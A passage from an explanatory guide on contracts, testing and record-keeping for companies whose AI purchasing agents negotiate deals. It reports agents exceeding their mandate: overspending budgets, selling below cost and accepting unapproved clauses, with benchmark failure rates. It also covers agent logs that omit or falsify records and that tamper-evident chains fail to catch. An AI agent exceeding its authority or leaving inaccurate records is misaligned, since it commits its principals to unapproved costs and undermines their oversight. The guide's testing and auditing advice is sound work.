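The settings test also covers objectives, which are harder to apply than numbers. A buyer whose agent bought cheap servers that don't fit its racks might claim that its objective was to get usable servers. If the buyer told the agent only to find the cheapest servers, the supplier should win that argument.

### What each notice option requires

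The draft has four versions of the exception. Option B has its own test. Options A, C and D use whichever definition of an unexpected outcome the parties chose, so they help the buyer only if the $14,000 order meets that definition.

| Option | What the buyer must do to escape the deal | If the buyer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Show that the order was an unexpected outcome | The order doesn't bind it |
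| B | Object promptly and get the supplier's agreement | The order binds it |
| C | Show that the order was an unexpected outcome and give prompt notice | Unclear |
| D | Show that the order was an unexpected outcome and give prompt notice | The order binds it |

Option A is risky for the supplier, which might ship the servers and learn weeks later that it never had a sale.

Option B's test is whether the buyer, rather than both parties, could reasonably have expected the order. The buyer should find this easier to satisfy, since it had just lowered the limit, although the supplier could reply that anyone who had examined the agent would have expected it to overspend. But even if the buyer satisfies the test, the two companies then review the order together, and the buyer escapes it only if the supplier agrees. The supplier will probably agree if it can resell the servers for more, and refuse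 otherwise.

With Option C, the buyer can also keep the order by giving prompt notice that it accepts. This helps if the company would have approved $14,000 anyway. It also lets the buyer watch the market for a while, then keep the servers if prices rise and reject them if prices fall. The draft doesn't state what happens if the buyer sends neither notice. The order seems not to bind the buyer, because the term frees it before mentioning notice, but the buyer may have broken its duty to tell the supplier.

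Option D removes that doubt, since a buyer that misses the deadline loses the exception. It is probably the best of the four for goods, because the supplier knows when it can safely pack them.

None of the options defines "prompt", and the companies should replace it with a fixed period, such as 24 hours, and a starting point. If the period starts at the order confirmation, the supplier gets certainty, but a buyer that first notices the order on an invoice will be too late. If it starts when the buyer discovers the problem, the supplier may wait weeks. The confirmation is the better starting point if the buyer's software alerts a person to each order.

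The companies should also specify who may send these notices. The draft defines an automated system's "actions" to include giving notices under the contract, so without a restriction, the agent that overspent could write to the supplier to confirm its own purchase.

### Who should bear the risk of a hidden limit

The main argument for leaving the risk with the buyer is that only the buyer can prevent the overspend. If the supplier had to absorb the loss, the buyer would have less reason to prevent overspending. The buyer might also lie after a fall in server prices, claiming that it had told its agent to stop at $10,000, and the supplier would have no way to check.

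However, a supplier might accept the risk for a fee. Suppose 0.5% of orders exceed a hidden limit, and the supplier loses $1,500 whenever a buyer rejects one. The average loss is $7.50 an order (0.5% × $1,500), so adding $10 to each order would more than cover this. The supplier would also have a financial reason to check unusual orders, which it lacks if the buyer bears all the risk. For example, it could ask a person at the buyer to confirm any order three times larger than usual. A supplier with hundreds of customers may be better at recognising a strange order than a small company using its first purchasing agent.

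This calculation assumes that errors are rare and unrelated, but one faulty instruction can affect every order an agent places. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* says a single error repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions could lead to lawsuits. If a bad software update caused 100 unauthorised orders in an afternoon, the supplier would lose $150,000 after collecting $1,000 in fees. It would need a cap on how many orders the buyer could reject.

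The companies can also prevent false claims about hidden limits. Before the talks, the buyer combines its limit with a long random number and sends the supplier a hash of the result. In a dispute, the buyer reveals both numbers and the supplier checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, the supplier could hash every plausible limit until it found a match. When the manager lowers the limit, the buyer sends a new hash, so the supplier learns that something has changed but not what.

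Few companies are likely to want all these arrangements for routine orders. A sensible default is that the supplier bears the risk of accepting an order above a limit stated in the contract, because its software can refuse such an order, while the buyer bears the risk if it keeps the limit secret. A buyer that wants protection for a secret limit should have to negotiate and pay for it.

### The other terms

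The framework agreement also needs to define key terms. It might define "place order" as making a final purchase, "authorised" as having the buyer's finance department's approval for the money, and "deadline" as the day the goods must reach the buyer's warehouse. It should also state which text is binding. If the final form overrides everything the agents wrote while bargaining, a maintenance contract that appears only in their messages is not part of the deal.

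A cancellation period is useful because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anything unexpected happened. The contract has to specify its length, who may cancel, whether the supplier must hold the stock meanwhile, and what cancelling costs. With a 2% fee, the buyer could leave the $14,000 deal for $280, probably less than a lawyer would charge to advise on whether the outcome counted as unexpected. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments in particular.

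They also recommend that contracts set standards of conduct, so that each company can design its agent to meet them and an arbitrator can apply them. The companies could agree that an agent may keep its limit secret but may not invent a rival offer. They could also ban subtler tactics, such as exploiting another agent's habit of accepting any change that lowers the price, or dealing fairly on small orders to gain trust and then cheating on a large one.

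A standard needs a penalty, such as a right to cancel any deal that the other side obtained by a false statement. The penalty will sometimes fall on a company that meant to comply. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can commit itself to fair dealing, but whether its agent deals fairly depends on how the agent interprets that commitment during the talks.

Each company in a dispute is likely to insist that its own agent acted correctly. The contract should name an arbitrator or court, state what evidence counts, and specify whether the supplier must stop shipping during the dispute. The European EDI model already gave companies a choice between arbitration and a named court. Software may eventually handle some of the procedure. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for contesting deals between agents, in which cryptographic proof that a transaction took place doesn't settle whether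 a company fulfilled the contract. The protocol is one person's draft and has not been accepted as a standard.

### Marketplace rules

Negotiating a framework agreement with every supplier would be slow. A marketplace can avoid this by putting the same terms in the contract that each user signs with it. The buyer and the supplier each agree with the marketplace on how automated systems may deal there, and those rules then apply to deals between them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also designed their terms for this use.

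Platforms can spread contract terms widely. Nenadic (2026), in *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting*, describes Apple's default licence for apps, which applies unless a developer opts out and now covers close to a million apps. Developers who write their own licence must still include certain terms that Apple requires. A server marketplace could similarly set a default cancellation period, which two companies could agree to change, and a mandatory ban on fake offers.

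A marketplace can also enforce some of its rules directly. It can reject an order with a missing field, hold every deal for four hours before confirming it, or suspend a company whose agent keeps breaking the standards of conduct. Two companies with an ordinary framework agreement would have to rely on each other to follow the rules, or go to court.

However, the rules must be part of the users' contracts. Quoine's website warning was not, so it did not help Quoine against B2C2. A server marketplace that wants to cancel obvious errors should include that power in the terms users accept when they register, and check that no other term makes orders irreversible.

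Some marketplaces may provide the agents as well as the rules. If the buyer and the supplier use the same system, the rules have to attribute each action by its type, so that an offer to sell servers is treated as the supplier's and an acceptance of that offer as the buyer's. The settings test for unexpected outcomes works only if the marketplace lets users set their own limits. Users should also consider that a marketplace that earns a commission on each completed sale may prefer short cancellation periods and narrow exceptions.

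### Companies with no prior contract

When the server buyer's agent finds a supplier on the open web, the two companies may have no prior agreement. Shopping and payment protocols don't fill this gap. According to the Legal Context Protocol, a project that stands to benefit from this claim, AP2 and UCP handle matters such as checkout and the delegation of payments but leave dispute resolution to others.

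The Legal Context Protocol is meant to supply the missing terms. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) introduced it in June as an open standard. A company publishes a file at a standard address on its website, where other companies' agents can find its legal terms. The companies can then attach a hash of the terms to the transaction record, so that neither can later produce a different version, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*. They can also add signed acceptance and links to dispute resolution.

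This would show which terms the supplier had published when the buyer's agent placed its order, but not that the agent had authority to accept them. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or problems of authority. If the agent had no permission to spend $14,000, it may have had no permission to accept the supplier's arbitration clause either. The buyer might also have published conflicting terms of its own, and countries have different rules for deciding which set applies.

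Legislation is unlikely to help these companies soon. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require providers of consumers' agents to let each consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Those duties would not protect a company buying servers.

A company that wants to deal with strangers can still control what its own agent accepts. Its lawyers can approve several sets of published terms, and its program can compare the hash of a supplier's terms with the hashes of the approved ones. If one matches and the order is small, the agent can place it. Otherwise a person should read the terms, and for a large purchase it may be worth signing a short framework agreement first.

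## Testing an agent against other companies' agents

A framework agreement can settle who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate, but a company deciding whether to let its agent close deals also needs to know how often that will happen. It can find out by running the agent in practice negotiations where no message can reach a real supplier or bank. In published experiments, older models often broke their limits, while the strongest recent ones rarely did. However, even a failure rate too low for most of these experiments to detect could produce dozens of unauthorised deals a year at a company that makes 50,000.

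### What to count

The server buyer should measure how often its agent:

1. offers or accepts a price above its limit
2. accepts a term outside its mandate, such as a maintenance contract
3. treats a deal as closed when the supplier does not, or as open when the supplier treats it as closed.

Ordinary code can count the price breaches. Testing for extra terms takes more work, because the testers have to write those terms into the supplier's messages. For example, if no test supplier offers maintenance, the testers can't tell whether the agent would accept it.

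Testers should compare the two sides' records after each run to find disagreements about whether a deal has closed. It helps to record each stage of closing separately. In the games that Pan and colleagues ran, an agent could first accept a proposal provisionally. Its user then approved the exact terms, which the game software attached to the agent's message, and both sides still had to give final confirmation. A purchasing agent that arranged delivery after only the provisional acceptance would be acting too early, and a test that recorded the stages could count such errors.

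The company also needs to know how many good deals the agent closes, because an agent that rarely agrees to anything will make few unauthorised commitments.

### An experiment with nine models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents broke price limits when language models acted for both the buyer and the seller. They collected 100 real products (cars, electronic devices and properties) with their retail prices, had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices, and sampled 50 of the products. Each of nine models bought every sampled product from each model, including itself, at five budget levels, which gave 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

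For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, the five budgets would be:

- $32,394 (120% of retail)
- $26,995 (retail)
- $24,296 (halfway between retail and wholesale)
- $21,596 (wholesale)
- $17,277 (80% of wholesale)

At the lowest budget, the agents should walk away, because every possible price breaks the buyer's limit, the seller's, or both. At $19,000, for example, the buyer can't afford the price and the seller loses money.

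The buyer had instructions not to exceed the budget under any circumstances, and the seller had instructions not to sell below the wholesale price. No program enforced either limit. GPT-4o extracted the latest price from the seller's messages and judged whether the buyer had accepted, had refused or wanted to continue.

| Model | Bought over budget, all budgets | Bought over budget, three lowest budgets | Sold below cost, all budgets |
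|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% | 7.91% |

The middle column is calculated from the published rates. No buyer overspent at the two highest budget levels, so all the breaches came from the other three-fifths of the negotiations. A test that used only those two levels would have found no breaches by any model.

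Most sellers also did worst at the lowest budget, where Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations. Even o4-mini sometimes sold below cost at that budget, though it never did at any other.

GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, but it also closed unusually few deals when selling, so its low rate may be partly because it tends not to agree to deals. Zhu and colleagues found that better negotiators generally had fewer problems, but they based this on only six models. The best negotiator overall, o3, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

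The experiment could not detect extra terms. Its instructions for extracting prices excluded warranties, insurance and accessories, and one of their examples was a product at $15,500 with an optional $1,200 warranty. If a buyer's agent with a $16,000 budget had accepted both, it would have spent $16,700, but the experiment would have recorded a purchase within budget. The experiment also couldn't detect disagreements about whether a deal had closed, because it counted a deal as soon as the judge decided that the buyer had accepted.

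All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are outdated. The design is still useful, especially the budgets that make a permitted deal impossible.

### Results for newer models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that makes goods for $30 a unit bargained with a buyer that resells them for $60 and has private information about demand. The agents had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and were instructed to reject any deal that would lose money.

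When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the three companies' strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) accepted no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations. The rate of loss-making deals was 0.6% for the middle tier and 19.2% for the weakest tier. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of any model, at 36.2%.

That is about 100 times GPT-4o-mini's over-budget rate in the earlier experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is the kind of limit. An agent can compare a budget directly with the price. To avoid a loss, the buyer's agent in the newer study had to estimate its sales from uncertain demand. Of the 138 loss-making deals, 109 came from buyers paying more than the goods would bring in. A failure rate therefore applies only to a particular model doing a particular job, so a company can't take it from somebody else's test. It is also safer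 to give an agent a maximum price than to tell it not to lose money.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 13 models in the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterparty. It counted critical violations, such as going beyond the agent's own price limit or taking a forbidden action. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, with violations in 2.06% of negotiations, followed by Grok 4.20 with 1.50%.

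In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so no permitted deal existed. Only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal in these cases, apparently once in 600 attempts. GLM-5.1 sometimes made offers beyond its own limit, but they didn't become deals because the simulated counterparty never accepts a price outside its own limit. A real supplier with a lower minimum might have accepted them. A company should therefore count unauthorised offers as well as completed deals.

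GPT-4o-mini was one of the seven models with no violations, but it closed only 52.2% of the deals it could have made. If the server buyer judged agents by violations alone, it would rank GPT-4o-mini equal to GPT-5.5, which closed 99.2%.

### Clauses hidden in the text

There is much less evidence on extra terms. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small safety test of them in AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks. In these tasks, a deal counts only when both agents produce identical contracts in a fixed format, which removes most doubt about whether it has closed. In the safety test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause in ordinary language, outside the fixed fields. Examples were a century-long right to refunds and a lifetime right to renew a lease at a frozen rent.

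Sellers built on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently noticed and refused such clauses. This is encouraging, because a seller that looked only at the price would have accepted. But Liu and colleagues treat the result only as a baseline. They did not vary how extreme the clauses were or use an attacker that changes its approach after a refusal, and they leave testing planted instructions to future work. AgenticPay covers shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, but not purchasing between companies.

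For the server buyer, plausible clauses are probably the hardest to refuse. A century of refunds is obviously absurd, but three years of maintenance is a normal thing to sell with a server, so the agent can refuse it only if it knows that its mandate excludes maintenance. A useful test would therefore include clauses ranging from a 30-day support trial that renews automatically to seven years of paid support, and put them in delivery notes and warranty texts as well as in the main offer.

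### How many trials are enough

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (success across repeated trials). A handful of negotiations can show that an agent is able to stay within its mandate, but it takes far more to show that it nearly always does.

Suppose an agent breaks its mandate in a fraction *p* of negotiations. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 5%. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore have at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing, so a clean result supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

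| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be up to | Unauthorised deals this allows in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the true number might be zero. But even a perfect score over 1,800 negotiations, like those in TERMS-Bench, can't rule out 83 unauthorised deals a year. If 50 deals each went $4,000 over the limit, as the $14,000 server purchase did, the company would be committed to $200,000 that nobody approved.

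One violation in 3,000 trials supports only the claim that the violation rate is below about 0.16%, or 79 deals a year. To support a rate below 0.1% despite one violation, the company would need about 4,750 trials, and it should choose the number of trials before it starts testing.

The company also shouldn't repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company rewords the agent's instructions after each failed test and the rewording makes no difference, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

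The trials must also be independent. A company could reach 3,000 by running 100 scenarios 30 times each. But if a failure depends mainly on the scenario, such as a supplier's particular wording, the test may be only slightly more informative than 100 trials, which would support a failure rate below 3%. It is better to vary the products, prices, clauses, message formats and counterparties than to repeat the same conversations.

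The scoring method can also limit what a test shows. If a language model judges the results and misses a fifth of the violations, 3,000 trials with no detected violations support an upper bound of 0.125% on the violation rate instead of 0.1%. The company can check the judge by planting known violations, as it would for human reviewers.

Liang and Xu had a second model, from a different company, reread 300 of their negotiations. The two readings matched on whether each deal had closed, but differed on one payment, because an agent had entered the unit price in the field for the total. A wider search found four such cases. In the server purchase, this mistake could hide the whole overspend. Eight servers at $1,750 each cost $14,000, but a program that read $1,750 as the total would approve the deal.

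### Real counterparties and model updates

A test measures how an agent performs against the counterparties it includes, but real suppliers can choose to behave differently. Suppose the server buyer's agent accepts an unwanted maintenance contract 10% of the time when a supplier hides one in the warranty text, and never otherwise. If 1% of the test suppliers do this, the agent's failure rate is 0.1%. If suppliers find that the trick works and start using it in 20% of real deals, the same agent's failure rate rises to 2%, or 1,000 of the 50,000 deals.

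A supplier may exploit a weakness in its customers' agents without meaning to, for example by trying several sales messages and keeping the one that sells the most maintenance. A company should therefore report failure rates separately for each situation, so that it can recalculate the overall rate if live deals turn out to have a different mix of situations.

When the agent's model is updated, the company has to start counting trials again, because the 3,000 clean trials tested a different system. A newer version can be worse at part of the job. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 66% of the available gains, compared with 69% for the older Opus 4.6. Neither broke a limit, but the company would have had to run the test to know that.

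The company should also test its agent again after changing its instructions, tools or order forms, since such changes can affect results even when the model stays the same. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share of the gains as a buyer rose from 42% to 51% against a seller using the same model. The company should keep the old version running until the new one passes, which requires a provider that doesn't replace models without notice. It can't control changes to its suppliers' agents and may not know about them.

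### Simulated counterparties, copies and shared tests

A simulated counterparty follows rules that the tester has written, and a language model may put its offers into words. The tester knows its limits and can give every agent the same negotiation. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to tell whose mistake caused a failure, which is difficult when the counterparty is another language model. Companies can also use their own price data. When the researchers switched to prices from an Amazon catalogue of 831 products, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same.

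A simulation includes only the behaviour its designers thought of. Agents in TERMS-Bench negotiate over a single price, so the test would never produce a deal in which two agents trade discounts for seven years of support.

Copies of the company's own agent are easy to set up, and they can bargain in free text and produce terms that nobody planned, but they are poor stand-ins for other companies' agents. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5.2 won 38% of the gains as a buyer against a copy of itself and 55% against the other companies' strongest models. A buyer that tested GPT-5.2 only on copies would have underestimated its share against those models by 17 percentage points.

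Testing an agent against copies of itself may also fail to reveal when it breaks its limits, although the evidence for this is weaker. The strongest models accepted no loss-making deals against their own copies, but they accepted three in 1,440 negotiations with other companies' models. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, out of 480 negotiations in which it sold to another company's model. At that rate, it would have about a 22% chance of accepting no loss-making deals in the experiment's 240 negotiations with its own copy, so the difference could be due to chance.

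Several companies could test the agents they actually use against each other in a shared environment. This should reveal the most about combinations of agents, including conflicting interpretations of "place order". There appears to be no published account of companies that trade with each other doing this, and Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods. The closest example may be an open competition by Vaccaro and colleagues, described by Liang and Xu, which ran 182,812 negotiations between agents with instructions from 286 people. But the participants were not companies with real mandates to protect.

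Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment for studying markets of AI agents, already provides some of the software. It handles more than two participants but, according to Liu and colleagues' comparison, doesn't support contracts with several terms. Companies would have to add terms for maintenance, delivery and warranties themselves.

The main obstacle is probably secrecy, since a buyer doesn't want its suppliers to learn its price limit or which clauses fool its agent. The companies could use invented limits and have a neutral operator, such as the marketplace, run the negotiations. The operator would tell each company about its own agent's breaches, and tell both sides only about disagreements over whether a deal closed and on what terms. A company might still enter a more careful version of its agent than the one it uses for live deals, so the operator should check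 that the versions match.

The three methods work best in sequence. A company can start with simulations, which can cheaply provide thousands of varied trials, and then use copies of its own agent, which can turn up unplanned terms. Agents built on other companies' models should come last. They are closer to real suppliers' agents, and the company can set them up itself even if no supplier will take part in a shared test.

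### What a pass should require

The company should start with the number of unauthorised deals it can tolerate. If the server buyer makes 50,000 deals a year and can accept at most 50 unauthorised ones, it needs 3,000 trials with no unauthorised deals. A trial is evidence about a type of failure only if that failure could have happened in it. If only 300 of the 3,000 trials include a hidden clause, they show only that the agent's failure rate on hidden clauses is below 1%, however well it did on price.

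The test should cover the whole system that will make live deals, including the program that enforces the mandate. The company needs separate results for what the agent tried to do and what the program let through. If the program lets through even one acceptance above a fixed price limit, the company should fail the system and repair the program, because comparing two numbers should never go wrong. The company can permit a small rate of failures that depend on reading text, such as missing an extra term in a warranty.

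A pass should also require that:

- the trials include impossible deals, limits that change during the talks, hidden clauses and ambiguous closing messages
- the counterparties use models from several companies, and at least one of them adapts its tactics after each refusal
- the two sides' records agree on whether each deal closed and on what terms
- the agent closes a reasonable share of the deals that its mandate allows
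- people check a sample of the results, including some that the judge marked as clean.

The pass should apply only to the kinds of deal in the test, and it should lapse when the company changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the order form. A buyer that can't run 3,000 varied trials can still use its agent for fewer deals. With 300 clean trials and 1,000 orders a year, the upper limit is ten unauthorised deals a year, and a cap of $2,000 on each order would limit their total value to $20,000.

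## Keeping records and responding to a disputed deal

When an unauthorised deal gets past a company's controls, the company has to find out what happened and respond before the goods ship. According to a commentary on Mondaq, many of these disputes are likely to depend on which company can prove its version of events. The commentary calls the hardest cases "misauthorized". In these cases, which include the server purchase, the company delegated something and every system involved was genuine, but the company still disputes the result.

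### What the interaction log must hold

An interaction log records an agent's messages, mandate checks and acts in its dealings with another company. To settle a dispute over the servers, the buyer's log would need these entries:

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every message sent and received, word for word | What did each side offer and accept? |
| Each mandate check, with the mandate's version and the result | Which limit was in force, and did anything enforce it? |
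| The credential shown | What did the supplier know about the agent's authority? |
| The terms each side stated before committing | Did both companies agree to the same deal? |
| Each approval, with the approver's name and the exact terms | Did a person approve this deal? |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | Which system made the deal, and can an engineer repeat the failure? |
| The time of each entry, from a trusted clock | In what order did things happen? |

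*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy. Similarly, a manager's click on "approve" is good evidence only if a system outside the agent recorded that she approved eight servers for $14,000.

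Zhao also examined a draft internet standard for identifying and authorising agents. Its minimum log entry includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A purchasing log that met only this minimum might record that an agent placed an order but omit the price.

### Why two private logs may not match

Two companies can each keep a careful log and still be unable to reconstruct the deal if nothing connects their records. For example, the buyer may file the negotiation under a purchase request number and the supplier under a quote number. Reid and colleagues add that without a shared way to identify agents, a reconstructed record can lead to an agent that belongs to neither company.

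The companies' clocks can also differ. If the supplier's clock is four minutes slow, its log will show the buyer's acceptance at 10:58, although the buyer's agent sent it at 11:02. This would matter if the supplier's offer expired at 11:00. The companies can avoid the problem by using times from a third party, such as the marketplace.

Some logs have gaps that nobody intended. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records that agent software keeps of its own runs. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the program refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made. A purchasing log with the same fault might omit an agent's attempt to check its limit.

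Companies can make their logs easier to match by putting a common deal number in every message and keeping each message's exact text. They need to arrange this before the agents start dealing, because nobody can reliably add a missing number or message afterwards.

### Signed, chained and shared records

A company can sign its log entries with a key that only it holds. If a buyer gives the supplier a signed entry for an acceptance at $14,000, the buyer can't credibly produce one for $9,000 later. Reid and colleagues recommend signing, but note that a signature proves only that the company committed to the record, not that the recorded event happened.

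Chaining log entries makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), a single edit invalidates every later link. However, the company that keeps the log could recalculate all the later hashes and sign the entries again. To rule this out, it has to give its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on a design that publishes these hashes on a blockchain. Two companies could do something similar more cheaply if each included its own log's latest hash in every message to the other.

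The underlying records can stay private because outsiders need only the hashes. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that others still have to trust a company that runs its own tamper-evident log.

A chain can also be intact when the record is false. Dai and colleagues added a chain to one coding agent's log and made the software write false records. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

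A record kept by somebody else is more useful than the agents' own logs. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the agents' software and the models. In one test, comparing it with the agents' logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. A counterparty or a marketplace can keep a second record too, but the study did not involve negotiations between companies, so those rates may not carry over.

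In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's message should sign a receipt for it. The receipt contains the time, the result, and hashes of the request and response. The receiver encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The log adds its own timestamp, which makes backdating harder. In the server purchase, the supplier would sign a receipt for the $14,000 acceptance and could not later deny receiving it.

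Figuera acknowledges that companies currently have no reason to issue such receipts. A supplier might also withhold one for an unwelcome message, such as a cancellation. The buyer would at least notice the missing receipt and could telephone the supplier.

A marketplace could instead keep a shared log of every message that passes through it, which both companies can check and neither can change. This log wouldn't show events inside either company, such as the manager's change to the limit, so the buyer would still need its own log. As with a secret limit, the buyer could share a hash of its entry for that change when it records it, then reveal the entry in a dispute.

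The buyer needs only one genuine message mentioning the limit to show that the supplier knew about it, but the supplier needs a complete record of the messages to show that nobody told it. Zhao similarly finds, in a formal analysis, that one documented exception can disprove a claim about all of an agent's actions, while supporting the claim requires a record that would have revealed any exception. If the necessary record is missing, Zhao recommends reporting that the question can't be decided, instead of assuming a violation.

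### The agent's own account

An agent's explanation after the deal is weak evidence because it may not be the real reason. Notes the agent wrote during the talks are somewhat better because they predate the dispute, but they are mainly useful as leads. For example, if the notes include the words "limit confirmed", an investigator should look for a matching request in the access system's log.

Using another language model to read the log doesn't solve this problem. Dai and colleagues gave agents' records to three models, which named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But the models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. When the researchers planted an invented sentence and asked one of the models what had happened, it repeated the sentence as the agent's report in all 14 cases. In a related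 test with three human readers, at least two of the three recognised only 37% of altered records as altered.

### Retention, confidentiality and the law

The log a buyer uses to prove its limit contains sensitive information, including the limit itself, the buyer's negotiating strategy and the supplier's prices. Keeping everything makes a leak more damaging and means a court may order the buyer to hand over embarrassing material, but a buyer that deletes records too early may be unable to prove its case. US sales law generally allows four years to sue over a sale of goods, so four years is a reasonable minimum for keeping records of completed deals. The buyer can delete records of most failed negotiations sooner.

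The company can also encrypt the contents of each entry and restrict who may read them. The system in *aiAuthZ* can clear the encrypted contents of an old entry while leaving the entry in place, so the chain still works. The company can then show that nobody removed an entry, although it no longer has the message.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law on AI logs, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't cover most purchasing agents. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include recruitment and credit scoring but not buying servers. According to Zhao, the requirement is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute, and *Agent Flight Recorder* points out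 that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

Ordinary record-keeping law applies whether a person or an agent placed the order. German merchants must keep commercial letters for six years, and Australian companies must keep financial records for seven. These duties cover documents such as orders and invoices, but probably not records of every mandate check. A company that kept only the required documents could prove it had bought the servers, but not that its agent's limit was $10,000.

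In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it deliberately destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company.

### The server purchase in two logs

Suppose both companies kept good logs and used the marketplace's clock. The main entries might be:

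| Time | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Agent reads mandate version 1, limit $20,000 | No entry |
| Monday 9:05 | Agent requests eight servers and shows a credential with no price limit | Agent receives the request and checks the credential |
| Tuesday 14:10 | Manager saves mandate version 2, limit $10,000 | No entry |
| Thursday 11:02 | Agent accepts $14,000 | Agent receives the acceptance |
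| Thursday 11:03 | Confirmation arrives | Agent confirms the order |
| Thursday 15:00 | No entry | Warehouse starts packing |
| Friday 9:20 | Manager reads the confirmation | No entry |
| Friday 9:40 | Manager asks the supplier to hold the order | Sales staff receive the request |

The Tuesday entry shows the manager knew about the $10,000 limit almost two days before the deal. The agent apparently never read the limit, since the buyer's log contains no mandate check after Monday. The buyer should confirm this against the access system's record of requests, in case its agent's log is incomplete.

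On Monday at 9:05, the supplier received a credential describing the agent's authority. The credential is the same in both logs and includes no price limit, and no later message includes one either. The supplier first heard of a problem on Friday at 9:40, after its warehouse had started packing.

This evidence helps the supplier more than the buyer, which will probably have to honour the deal or pay to get out of it. If the buyer learns this early, it can avoid months of legal fees.

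### Responding to the deal

On Friday morning, the buyer should take the following steps, completing the first four within hours, without waiting to learn exactly why the agent overspent.

1. Stop the agent from making new deals. The buyer should revoke its credential, block its acceptances and stop any helpers it has started. It should pause the agent instead of deleting it, because deletion could destroy evidence. If the buyer delays, the agent may place more orders with the same fault.
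2. Halt performance without accepting the goods. The finance team should hold the payment, and the warehouse should leave the servers unopened if they arrive. If the payment has already gone through, it will be hard to recover, and using the servers could ratify the deal. The buyer should describe this as a pause, because if the contract is valid, an outright refusal to perform would breach it. For the same reason, it needs to resolve the dispute before the payment is due or get the supplier to agree to a delay.
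3. Preserve both logs. The buyer should turn off automatic deletion, copy its log and the agent's settings, and ask the supplier, the marketplace and the agent's vendor in writing to keep their records. If somebody updates the agent first, the settings that caused the overspend may disappear. In one of Zhao's examples, a storage migration destroyed an hour of permission records, and nobody could then tell whether an email had been approved.
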